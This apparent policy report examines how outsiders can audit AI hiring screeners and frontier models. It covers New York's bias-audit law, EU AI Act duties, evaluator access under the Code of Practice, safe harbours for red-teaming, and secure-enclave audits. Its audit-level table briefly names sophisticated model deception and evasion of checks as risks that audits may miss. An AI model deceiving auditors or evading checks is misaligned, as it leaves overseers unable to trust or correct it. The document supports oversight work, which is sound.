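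The same test could be much harder to run through the finished screener. If the employer's subscription allowed 200 applications a day, 20,000 submissions would take 100 days, and the software firm might update the product several times during that time. The employer may also have to enter the CVs through a web form and pay for each one.

*Frontier AI Auditing* treats timely black-box access through an API as the minimum for outside testers, preferably with adjustable settings such as the randomness of the answers and the amount of reasoning. A software firm that builds a hiring screener on a rented model often has these controls, but an employer that uses the screener may not.

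### Whether the fault is in the model or the system

Suppose the CV screener takes 20 points off applicants with a career gap. The model may have learned this from its training data, or the software firm may have told it to prefer "steady careers". The employer cannot tell from the scores alone which of these is the cause. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that an auditor with only black-box access cannot study a system's filters separately from the rest of the system.

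The software firm is in a much better position, because it has the screener's logs and instructions. It can first check the logs to see whether the model received the whole CV. If the software lost a page, the fault occurred before the CV reached the model.

The firm can then change one part of the screener at a time and submit the same CVs again:

| Test | Score difference if the model is the cause | Score difference if the instructions are the cause |
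|---|---|---|
| The screener as sold | 20 points | 20 points |
| Same model, neutral instructions | About 20 points | Close to zero |
| Different model, same instructions | Close to zero | About 20 points |

In practice, the difference could be 8 points with neutral instructions and 9 with another model, which would suggest that the instructions and the model reinforce each other. For example, one model might take "steady careers" to mean no long breaks, while another takes it to mean few changes of employer. The firm could then reduce the problem by rewriting the instruction, even though the model contributes to it. Two models may also share a bias, so the firm should try several before it rules out the original model as a cause.

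An outside auditor can run these tests only if she knows which model the screener uses and has the firm's instructions. Otherwise, she can send the CVs to the model the screener probably uses, with her own instructions. A large difference in the scores would be a reason to suspect the model, but a small one would not rule it out, because the firm's instructions might bring out a bias that hers do not.

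Even the software firm cannot fully isolate the model, because its requests pass through the model company's filters and hidden instructions. Where several companies offer the same model, the firm can compare their services. For example, Abraham and Bucknall report that Microsoft's Azure applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. If the career-gap difference appeared only on Azure, the filter would be a likely cause, though the two services could differ in other ways.

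Sometimes only the company can identify why a model's answers changed. Chauvin and colleagues recount three occasions in 2025 when Grok ran on X with altered system prompts. Its developer, xAI, blamed employees acting without permission for two of them and a faulty update for the third. Users could see that Grok's answers had changed, but they needed xAI's records to confirm who had changed the instructions and why.

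## New York's hiring audits: disclosure left to the deployer

An outsider can test a CV screener only if she knows that an employer uses one. New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to make the use of such tools public by requiring employers to publish yearly bias audits. But each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders have no list of covered employers.

### What an employer must publish

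The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The law covers tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same CV screener and only one would need an audit. Applicants can't see how much weight a recruiter gives the score.

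The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score), then divides each share by the highest group's share. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply through the screener, and 216 of the men and 184 of the women score above the median. The shares are 54% and 46%, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.85.

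US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws would still apply. The published ratio can also miss a larger gap among the applications recruiters read. If they read only the top 40, and 30 of these come from men and 10 from women, the women's ratio at that stage is 0.33, but the published figure is still 0.85.

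The auditor needs the scores and the applicants' sex and ethnicity, but not the model's weights or training data, so a model company could not stop this kind of audit by refusing to cooperate.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

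| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those hiring warehouse staff. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

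Wright and colleagues do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden the audit on an obscure page of its website or decided not to publish it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell which explanation is true. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

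Employers also have a financial reason not to post an unfavorable audit. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which comes to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and an unfavorable audit would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market fall below that level. This pattern is consistent with selective publication but does not prove it.

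A larger collection shows that some employers do publish unfavourable figures. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 reports posted by November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. The two studies are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and only one has to be below 0.8 for the audit to count towards the 53%. The collection still included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

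### What a published audit can hide

A published audit may reveal little about the employer that posted it. The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer posting the audit. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably posted results from the same underlying analyses of tools made by HireVue, a supplier of hiring software.

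Pooling can also hide differences between jobs. If a tool favours men for engineering posts and women for office posts, the combined ratio may look fair. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study in which tools could pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In some of these audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results can't show how the tool treats anyone.

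Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or ethnicity of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 women (40%) and 45% of men, so the women's ratio is 0.89. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 80 out of 300 and their ratio to 0.59. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.33.

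Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. For 70% of the ratios, the true figure could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is still large given that some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness.

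Many reports also left out the tool's version. A software firm might switch to a new language model a month after the audit, and the employer's website could show the old results for another 11 months.

### How auditors got data from vendors

Most employers rent their hiring tools, so the vendor often holds the data that the auditor needs. The law places duties only on employers and employment agencies, partly because many vendors are based outside the city. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access and what evidence to collect.

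For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field well. One called the vendor's cooperation "key" and described having to be quite aggressive to get the data. Two others reported that non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked access. Vendors worried about exposing their technology or sensitive personal data, and auditors often had to work through an interface or database that gave them only a limited selection of the data.

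One auditor said that some clients shared little data at first and gave full access only after the early results indicated a problem. Other clients had no data on sex or ethnicity and believed their tools therefore could not be biased. One client assumed that half of its applicants were women. The rules forbid guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity, but auditors said it still happened, often based on names.

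The choice of data is another weak point. One auditor said it would be very easy to get excellent results by picking certain rows from a client's records. An auditor who depends on the client and vendor for access may not be able to tell whether they have already selected the data this way.

### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 2,494 complaints in 2025 about issues such as time off, schedules and delivery workers' pay. Workers usually notice when a payment is missing, but rejected applicants may never learn that software scored them.

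Filing a complaint was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the DCWP, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

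The DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as audit quality and auditor independence. The DCWP had taken the 32 names from lists of companies that had already published audits, so it did not check employers that had disclosed nothing.

Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows the DCWP to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, although Wright and colleagues had read it as not giving the DCWP that power. The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding possible violations that no one had complained about,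 which is the measure most likely to reach employers that publish nothing.

The law's main duties appear to have stayed the same in 2026. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026), two lawyers writing for employers, still described significant gaps in its enforcement. The New York City Council's Local Law 25 of 2026, *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, orders research into how such tools affect employees. A bill from May would create an office to handle complaints about AI.

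The DCWP itself has changed more, with a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a division for data-driven investigations, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that he has also emphasised enforcing existing laws. If he looks for unpublished audits on his own initiative, he will go further than the DCWP promised the Comptroller.

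### What the AI Act asks of an employer

The EU's AI Act does not require employers to publish bias ratios. Their duties under the Act, mainly in Article 26, will apply to hiring tools from December 2027. The table shows what an employer that subscribes to the CV screener could do on its own.

| Duty | Who has it | What the employer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the tool (Article 26) | Every employer | Train recruiters, and check how they use the scores | Clear instructions, known limits and notice of changes |
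| Keep logs (Article 26) | Every employer, for logs it controls | Store them for at least six months | Logs on the software firm's servers |
| Inform applicants (Article 26) | Every employer | Write and send the notice | Confirmation that the product uses AI, if this is unclear |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and private providers of public services | Describe its hiring process, the people affected and its complaints procedure | Information about the tool's risks |
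| Register its use of the tool (Article 49) | Public authorities | Make the entry in the EU database | The software firm's own entry for the tool |
| Explain a decision (Article 86) | Every employer, if an affected applicant asks | Explain how the score influenced the decision | Reasons for the score |

Article 27 requires a town hall to carry out an impact assessment before it first uses a hiring tool and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. The same applies to a private hospital that provides a public service, but not to an ordinary private company hiring its own staff. Employers covered by the rule can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the tool's provider, if the case is similar. An employer that copies the provider's assessment may therefore learn little about its own applicants.

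The duty to explain decisions is harder to divide between the companies. Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Suppose the screener gave an applicant 41 points and the recruiter read only applications above 60. The employer can tell her this without help. She will probably want to know why she got 41, and the employer could at best find part of the answer by testing altered versions of her CV. It is unsettled how much of the score Article 86 requires the employer to explain.

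Employers have less freedom to decide that the EU AI Act does not apply to them than they do under New York's law. The Act classifies hiring tools mainly by their intended purpose, which the provider sets, and not by how much weight a recruiter gives the score. It makes an exception for systems that do only minor tasks, unless they profile people, which a tool that ranks applicants almost certainly does. Wright and colleagues recommended a similar approach for New York, with rules that cover any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it.

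### How far the comparison goes

In the EU, providers must register high-risk hiring tools in a public database, and public authorities must also register their own use of them, with a summary of the impact assessment. Private employers don't have to register their use, so a gap in public information will remain. Someone who repeated the Cornell search in Europe in 2028 could look up which tools were on the market, but would usually need a notice given to an applicant to find out which private companies used them.

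National authorities would be in a better position than the DCWP because they could ask the software firm which employers subscribe. The next section covers ways for outsiders to get access from the model company without going through the deployer.

New York's results are a poor basis for predicting how many employers will comply in the EU, where the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is much higher, at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for large companies. US employers also have to keep demographic records about hiring. Many European employers have little data on applicants' ethnicity, so even willing ones might be unable to calculate the ratios that New York requires.

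Employers in both New York and the EU could easily be reluctant to disclose bad results. An employer that suspends the screener under Article 26 because of a risk must inform the software firm and the authority. Reporting unfair scores may also give rejected applicants grounds to sue, so an employer may prefer not to look for such scores.

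## Giving evaluators and researchers access directly from the provider

An auditor who gets access from the model's provider does not need an employer to disclose anything and can test the model without knowing who uses it. However, the auditor will not learn what recruiters do with the scores. The EU's Code of Practice already provides for such access, and some companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models. A legal right of access to AI models and regular audits of them by professional firms are still mostly proposals.

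| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who can refuse | What the outsider may publish | Do deployers learn the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | A model company that has signed | The company, by not signing or by using an exception | Tests after release: findings, usually within 30 business days. Tests before release: the Code gives no right to publish | Only if someone publishes them |
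| Safe harbour | Nobody; the researcher uses an ordinary account | The company, by making no promise | Findings, usually 90 days after reporting them | Yes, if the researcher publishes |
| Right modelled on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | A regulator, which orders the company to comply | The regulator; the company can only ask for changes | Results, which must be free to read | Yes |
| Professional audit | The company, under a contract | The company, unless a law or customer demands an audit | A summary | They get the summary |

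### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but it does not require outside evaluators. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, agree to have independent external evaluators test such models for systemic risks before release, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. The Code does not specify whether a fee for the evaluation counts as financial dependence, which matters because one large contract could provide much of a small evaluator's income.

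Evaluators must get "adequate access", which can include:

- the model's activations and gradients (gradients show how small changes to an input would affect the output)
- its raw output scores and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers
- a version with as few safeguards as possible
- its system prompt, earlier test results and relevant training data

An integrator that pays to use the model has no right to most of this access. The Code also requires enough time, computing power and engineering help, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests. But companies need to provide each kind of access only "as appropriate", so in practice they decide what a test requires.

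The tests must cover four risks: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must cover discrimination only if the company identifies it as a systemic risk of its model. An evaluator could therefore spend a month testing the model behind the CV screener without testing it on any CVs.

One of two exceptions lets a company skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must not score noticeably higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must have no reason to expect materially more risk. The reference can be a model from before July 2025 that no outsider evaluated, provided nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable. A new flagship model will rarely qualify, but a smaller, cheaper one might. A firm that scores thousands of CVs a day has good reason to choose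 a cheap model.

The company may also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find qualified ones. It must treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Companies may need this exception often. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff to assess the most capable models.

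After a model's release, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission. Models that are similarly safe or safer are again exempt.

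Signatories also promise not to sue these evaluators or close their accounts because of their tests or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. The promise seems to cover only evaluators chosen under the Code, so an academic who tests the model with an ordinary account would have to rely on the company's general terms.

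Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. They must still follow the Act but have not promised to admit outside evaluators.

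Some companies outside the Code are easier to examine than those that signed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) noted that Meta and DeepSeek had published the weights of their leading models, so researchers did not have to ask for access. Anthropic had given employee-level access to one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

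The results of external evaluations under the Code go mainly to the AI Office, in a report that explains how they influenced the decision to release the model. An employer has no right to this report, and the provider has to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Promises not to sue or ban researchers

Many researchers test models without any special arrangement with the provider. To find out whether a model gives dangerous or abusive answers, they often have to ask questions that the company's terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Replacing suspended accounts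 cost hundreds of dollars. The evidence comes from the researchers' own experience and that of their colleagues, so it leaves out people who were too worried to start such research.

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises:

- **Legal protection:** The company will not sue over good-faith research under US laws against hacking and bypassing copy protection, and waives any terms that forbid the research.
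- **Account protection:** The company will make all reasonable efforts to keep researchers' accounts open. It will have independent reviewers assess research proposals, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts that it closed wrongly.

In return, researchers must respect privacy, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, roughly twice the delay the Code allows.

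The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their policies for security research, so a researcher who embarrassed either company could not have been sure that the policy would protect her. Under the proposal, a researcher could show in court afterwards that she had followed the rules.

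Attackers could pretend to be researchers to keep their accounts open. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profits approve researchers, give them traceable access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta already had a similar arrangement with the University of Michigan for social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose only a few partners and exclude its critics.

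A safe harbour does not give access to the weights or training data, and a company's promise does not prevent a public prosecutor from bringing charges. The proposed text also refers to US law, so a European auditor would need a version that covers the laws of her own country.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Under this wording, a university's study of hiring bias might qualify, but a commercial auditor's probably would not. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

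HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's decision four years earlier to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main hacking law. The safe harbour protects people who test a company's models only once that company has adopted it.

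Legislators could make such protection compulsory. Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour for public-interest benchmarking. *Frontier AI Auditing* also supports legal protection, but warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports of AI flaws and a shared channel for sending them to all affected companies. The firm behind the CV screener could then learn of a fault in the model from a researcher who had never heard of the screener.

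### Why more documentation may not be enough

The Code and safe harbours both leave the model provider with a lot of control over access. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine what happens when a company controls the evidence against itself.

In their model, a vendor decides how easy its AI is to audit and how much effort to put into preventing harm. A deployer buys the AI only if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, such as having a set of required documents, and then decides how closely to monitor it. The regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence of a problem.

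The vendor meets only the minimum standard, because making the product easier to audit costs money and increases the chance of a penalty. A deployer that cannot easily change vendors gains little from finding faults, so it monitors less. The vendor then has less reason to prevent harm, even though its paperwork is complete. Burnat and Davidson call this "proxy compliance".

The vendor's effort to prevent harm, *e*, is:

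*e* = (penalty ÷ cost of prevention) × (*H* + Δ)

*H* is the pressure from the vendor's own evidence and the deployer's monitoring, and Δ is the pressure from independent checks. In the example, the fraction equals 1 and the chance of harm without any prevention is 60%. Each 0.01 of effort lowers the chance of harm by one percentage point, until it reaches zero.

| Situation | *H* | Δ | Chance of harm |
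|---|---|---|---|
| Changing vendors is hard | 0.23 | 0 | 37% |
| Changing vendors is easier | 0.33 | 0 | 27% |
| Changing vendors is easier, with strong independent checks | 0.18 | 1 | 0% |

The independent checks are enough to produce the last result. In this example, a Δ of about 0.42 would eliminate the harm no matter how hard it was to change vendors.

In this model, a higher minimum standard for documentation also reduces harm, and in the example the highest possible standard would eliminate it. But this assumes that the vendor's documents are informative. If they were only a tenth as informative, the same equations would give a 44% chance of harm with the highest standard when changing vendors is hard. The numbers are illustrative, so the model cannot predict how much harm a real audit would prevent. It does show the need to check whether the documents required by a rule would help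 anyone detect a fault.

Burnat and Davidson count provider-controlled documentation under the AI Act towards the vendor's own evidence, and they count regulator-controlled evaluations towards Δ. Evaluations by external evaluators under the Code probably fall between the two, because the provider chooses the evaluators.

### A legal right of access for researchers

Burnat and Davidson point to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act as an existing rule that strengthens independent checks. It gives researchers access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The procedure has four steps:

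1. A researcher applies to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU establishment. She can also apply through the regulator in her own country, which makes a first assessment.
2. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can protect the data. Her project must need the data to study systemic risks in the EU or how platforms reduce them, and she must commit to publishing the results free of charge.
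3. If she meets the conditions, the regulator orders the platform to give her access by a certain date.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may do so only if it does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.

This procedure opened on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The best-known disputes so far concern a simpler right in the same article, to access data that is already public, such as posts. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December, it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. That decision came two years after the investigation began, so researchers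 with a legal right to data may still wait a long time if a platform resists.

Article 40 does not cover general-purpose models as such. A researcher could ask X for data on how images made with Grok spread across the platform, but could not use the article to request data from an unrelated company whose model runs a CV screener. Burnat and Davidson see Article 40 as an example of a right that could help, but caution that it cannot be applied to AI models without adaptation.

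A version for AI models would have to define what researchers can access. The existing article is about data, but a researcher studying a model may also need to examine its internal values, see how customers use it or run old versions, such as the one that gave the applicant with the career gap 41 points. Access could also include training data, since the Digital Services Act's recitals mention it among the things regulators may request from platforms.

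Such a right would suit universities better than employers. An auditor hired by an employer to check its screener would probably fail the test of commercial independence. But employers could read the published research for free, and the model company could not choose researchers it expected to be friendly.

### Professional audits at four levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors regularly examine companies whose AI is at most a year behind the best available. They would check the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a well-behaved public product can distract from a riskier system elsewhere. The proposal has four levels of assurance, each with deeper access than the one before:

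| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, some internal information, key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and abilities that only skilled prompting reveals |
| 2: moderate | Several months or more | Some model internals, parts of the training data, incident records, staff from several departments | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples |
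| 3: high | Several years | All models' internals, the training data, continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

The proposal, published in January 2026, recommends level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible at the time. These are loose estimates, and the cost of a real audit would depend on its scope.

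An employer is unlikely to pay $1 million to audit the model behind one hiring tool, but if 5,000 integrators shared that cost, each would pay $200. They would still have to test their own products, because the audit would not cover the instructions written for a hiring tool. The audit could cover hiring bias as unintended behaviour that harms other people, although the auditor might concentrate on more dangerous failures.

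The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public, including deployers, would get a summary of the scope, level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary was fair. METR set a precedent for this when it read an unredacted safety document and then stated publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

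The conclusions would apply only to particular model versions and settings, and would lapse or be downgraded after a material change. The software firm could then see that an audit no longer covered the model it was renting, which it could not learn from a report that gave only a date.

### Who pays, and who chooses the auditor

Philanthropists and the AI companies themselves currently pay for most outside assessments. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, an evaluator may hope for another contract or early access to the next model. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this danger to the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It lists other possible sources of funding, such as insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers or an industry levy, but does not choose between them. For a level 3 audit, it says that someone other than the audited company must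 pay.

Insurers have a strong interest in accurate results because they pay for the losses, but they may care less about harm that rarely leads to a claim, such as a CV score that is a few points too low. Employers might want to know about hiring bias, but New York's experience suggests that some would prefer not to have it documented. A levy avoids both problems, as long as the companies that pay it cannot choose the auditor.

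The proposal also contains several safeguards for independence:

- Lead auditors may not hold shares directly in a company they audit, and other team members must disclose theirs.
- People moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, must wait for a certain period.
- Audit firms must keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on one client for much of their income.
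- An oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises US financial auditors, can inspect auditors' work and withdraw their accreditation.

In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees can count as a threat to the auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few clients. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if audits became common. That interest is a good reason for someone else to set the rules on fees and accreditation.

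### Objections to giving outsiders access

The strongest objection to deeper access is the security of model weights, as it was in the dispute over the Commission's powers. But auditors can work on the company's premises or on a monitored device without taking the weights away, and different team members can examine different parts. Companies already use similar arrangements to let potential buyers inspect their secrets before a merger. The Code allows on-site access and requires evaluators to have suitable security procedures. The next section covers technical methods for protecting both sides' secrets.

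The auditor's test questions must stay secret too, so the Code restricts what signatories may do with evaluators' inputs and outputs. Confidentiality becomes a problem for deployers when it also covers the results. A summary that reports "no serious problems" doesn't much help a software firm that needs to know which languages and occupations the auditor tested. The firm could get this information under a confidentiality agreement without seeing the model's weights or the auditor's questions.

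Cost is a more serious objection for small companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that some start-ups might abandon a product if they had to pay for an audit. It also warns that making audits compulsory before there are enough auditors could encourage quick, poor work. The Code offers small companies help from the AI Office but doesn't specify how much.

Factors other than money can also compromise an auditor. Burnat and Davidson note that auditors and the companies they examine can share an interest in appearing rigorous. In their model, an audit done only for show adds little to Δ. Having the company audit itself would not solve this. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, point out that outsiders rarely see the results of internal audits and do not regard them as independent.

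Researchers with ordinary accounts are the hardest for the company to influence, because they need no contract with it, but they also have the least access. Professional auditors could see much more, but they depend on the company's cooperation unless the law requires it. A right like Article 40 could combine deep access with independence, because a regulator would decide who gets access. The Commission can already combine the two in its own evaluations by appointing outside experts, but the findings may never reach deployers.

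### Reports from people inside the company

Auditors can easily miss documents they do not know exist, but employees may know about them. The AI Office has a whistleblower tool through which people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models can report possible violations of the Act. The European Commission promises to keep the reports confidential. The provider cannot refuse the disclosure, because employees report directly to the AI Office.

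For example, an engineer might know that her company tested its model on CVs, found that it penalised career gaps and left this out of the documentation for integrators. If she told the AI Office, it could request the test report by name under Article 91, instead of asking broadly about the model's limitations. An employee could also report an incident that the company had failed to disclose, as OpenAI failed to disclose the RubyGems incident.

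A whistleblower's report is weaker evidence than an audit because one employee may have seen only part of the work or misunderstood it. The AI Office would still have to check the claim and has no general duty to tell employers that use the model.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. The Code adds little, because it mentions not retaliating against employees who inform the authorities about systemic risks only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The engineer who reported the hiring test would therefore do better to rely on the law than on the fact that her employer signed the Code.

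## Audits in which the provider keeps the model and the data

A model company that refuses to hand over its weights can still prove some things about them. It can run an auditor's test inside protected hardware, publish a cryptographic proof that its model gave a certain answer, or let a verifier recheck samples of its training record. Protected hardware can also keep the auditor's test questions secret from the company.

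### Running a test inside protected hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer burns a unique secret into each chip, and the chip uses this secret to sign a list of hashes of the software in the enclave. The signed list is called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and any change to the software would produce a different hash.

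Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose an audit with these steps:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and on the program that marks the answers.
2. An enclave starts, creates an encryption key and signs an attestation of its software. The company and the auditor both check that it is running the software they expect.
3. The company uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
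4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. It signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the questions and the marking program. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the model has the same hash and signs each answer.

The last step matters most to an employer, because an audit report alone does not prove which model is answering its requests.

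The prototype ran Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's enclaves. These had no graphics processor and little memory, so the researchers used a compressed version of the model.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

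The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times, but in their table this figure compares the two machines without enclaves. At the prototype's speed, the 40-million-token bias test priced earlier would cost about $2,300 and take eight months on one machine.

An enclave can certify that a compressed model came from a larger one, but not that both would pass the same test. If the employer's screener uses the full model, the authority should test the full model.

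Graphics processors with enclaves remove most of the overhead. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 processor, where the enclave reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with a single request.

### Pilots with Anthropic, Google and two government institutes

In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried an H100 enclave with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined that lets organisations approve and run code on each other's private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as a small test with stand-ins for the real secrets. The model was GPT-2, which anyone can download, and the test data was five rows from a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code.

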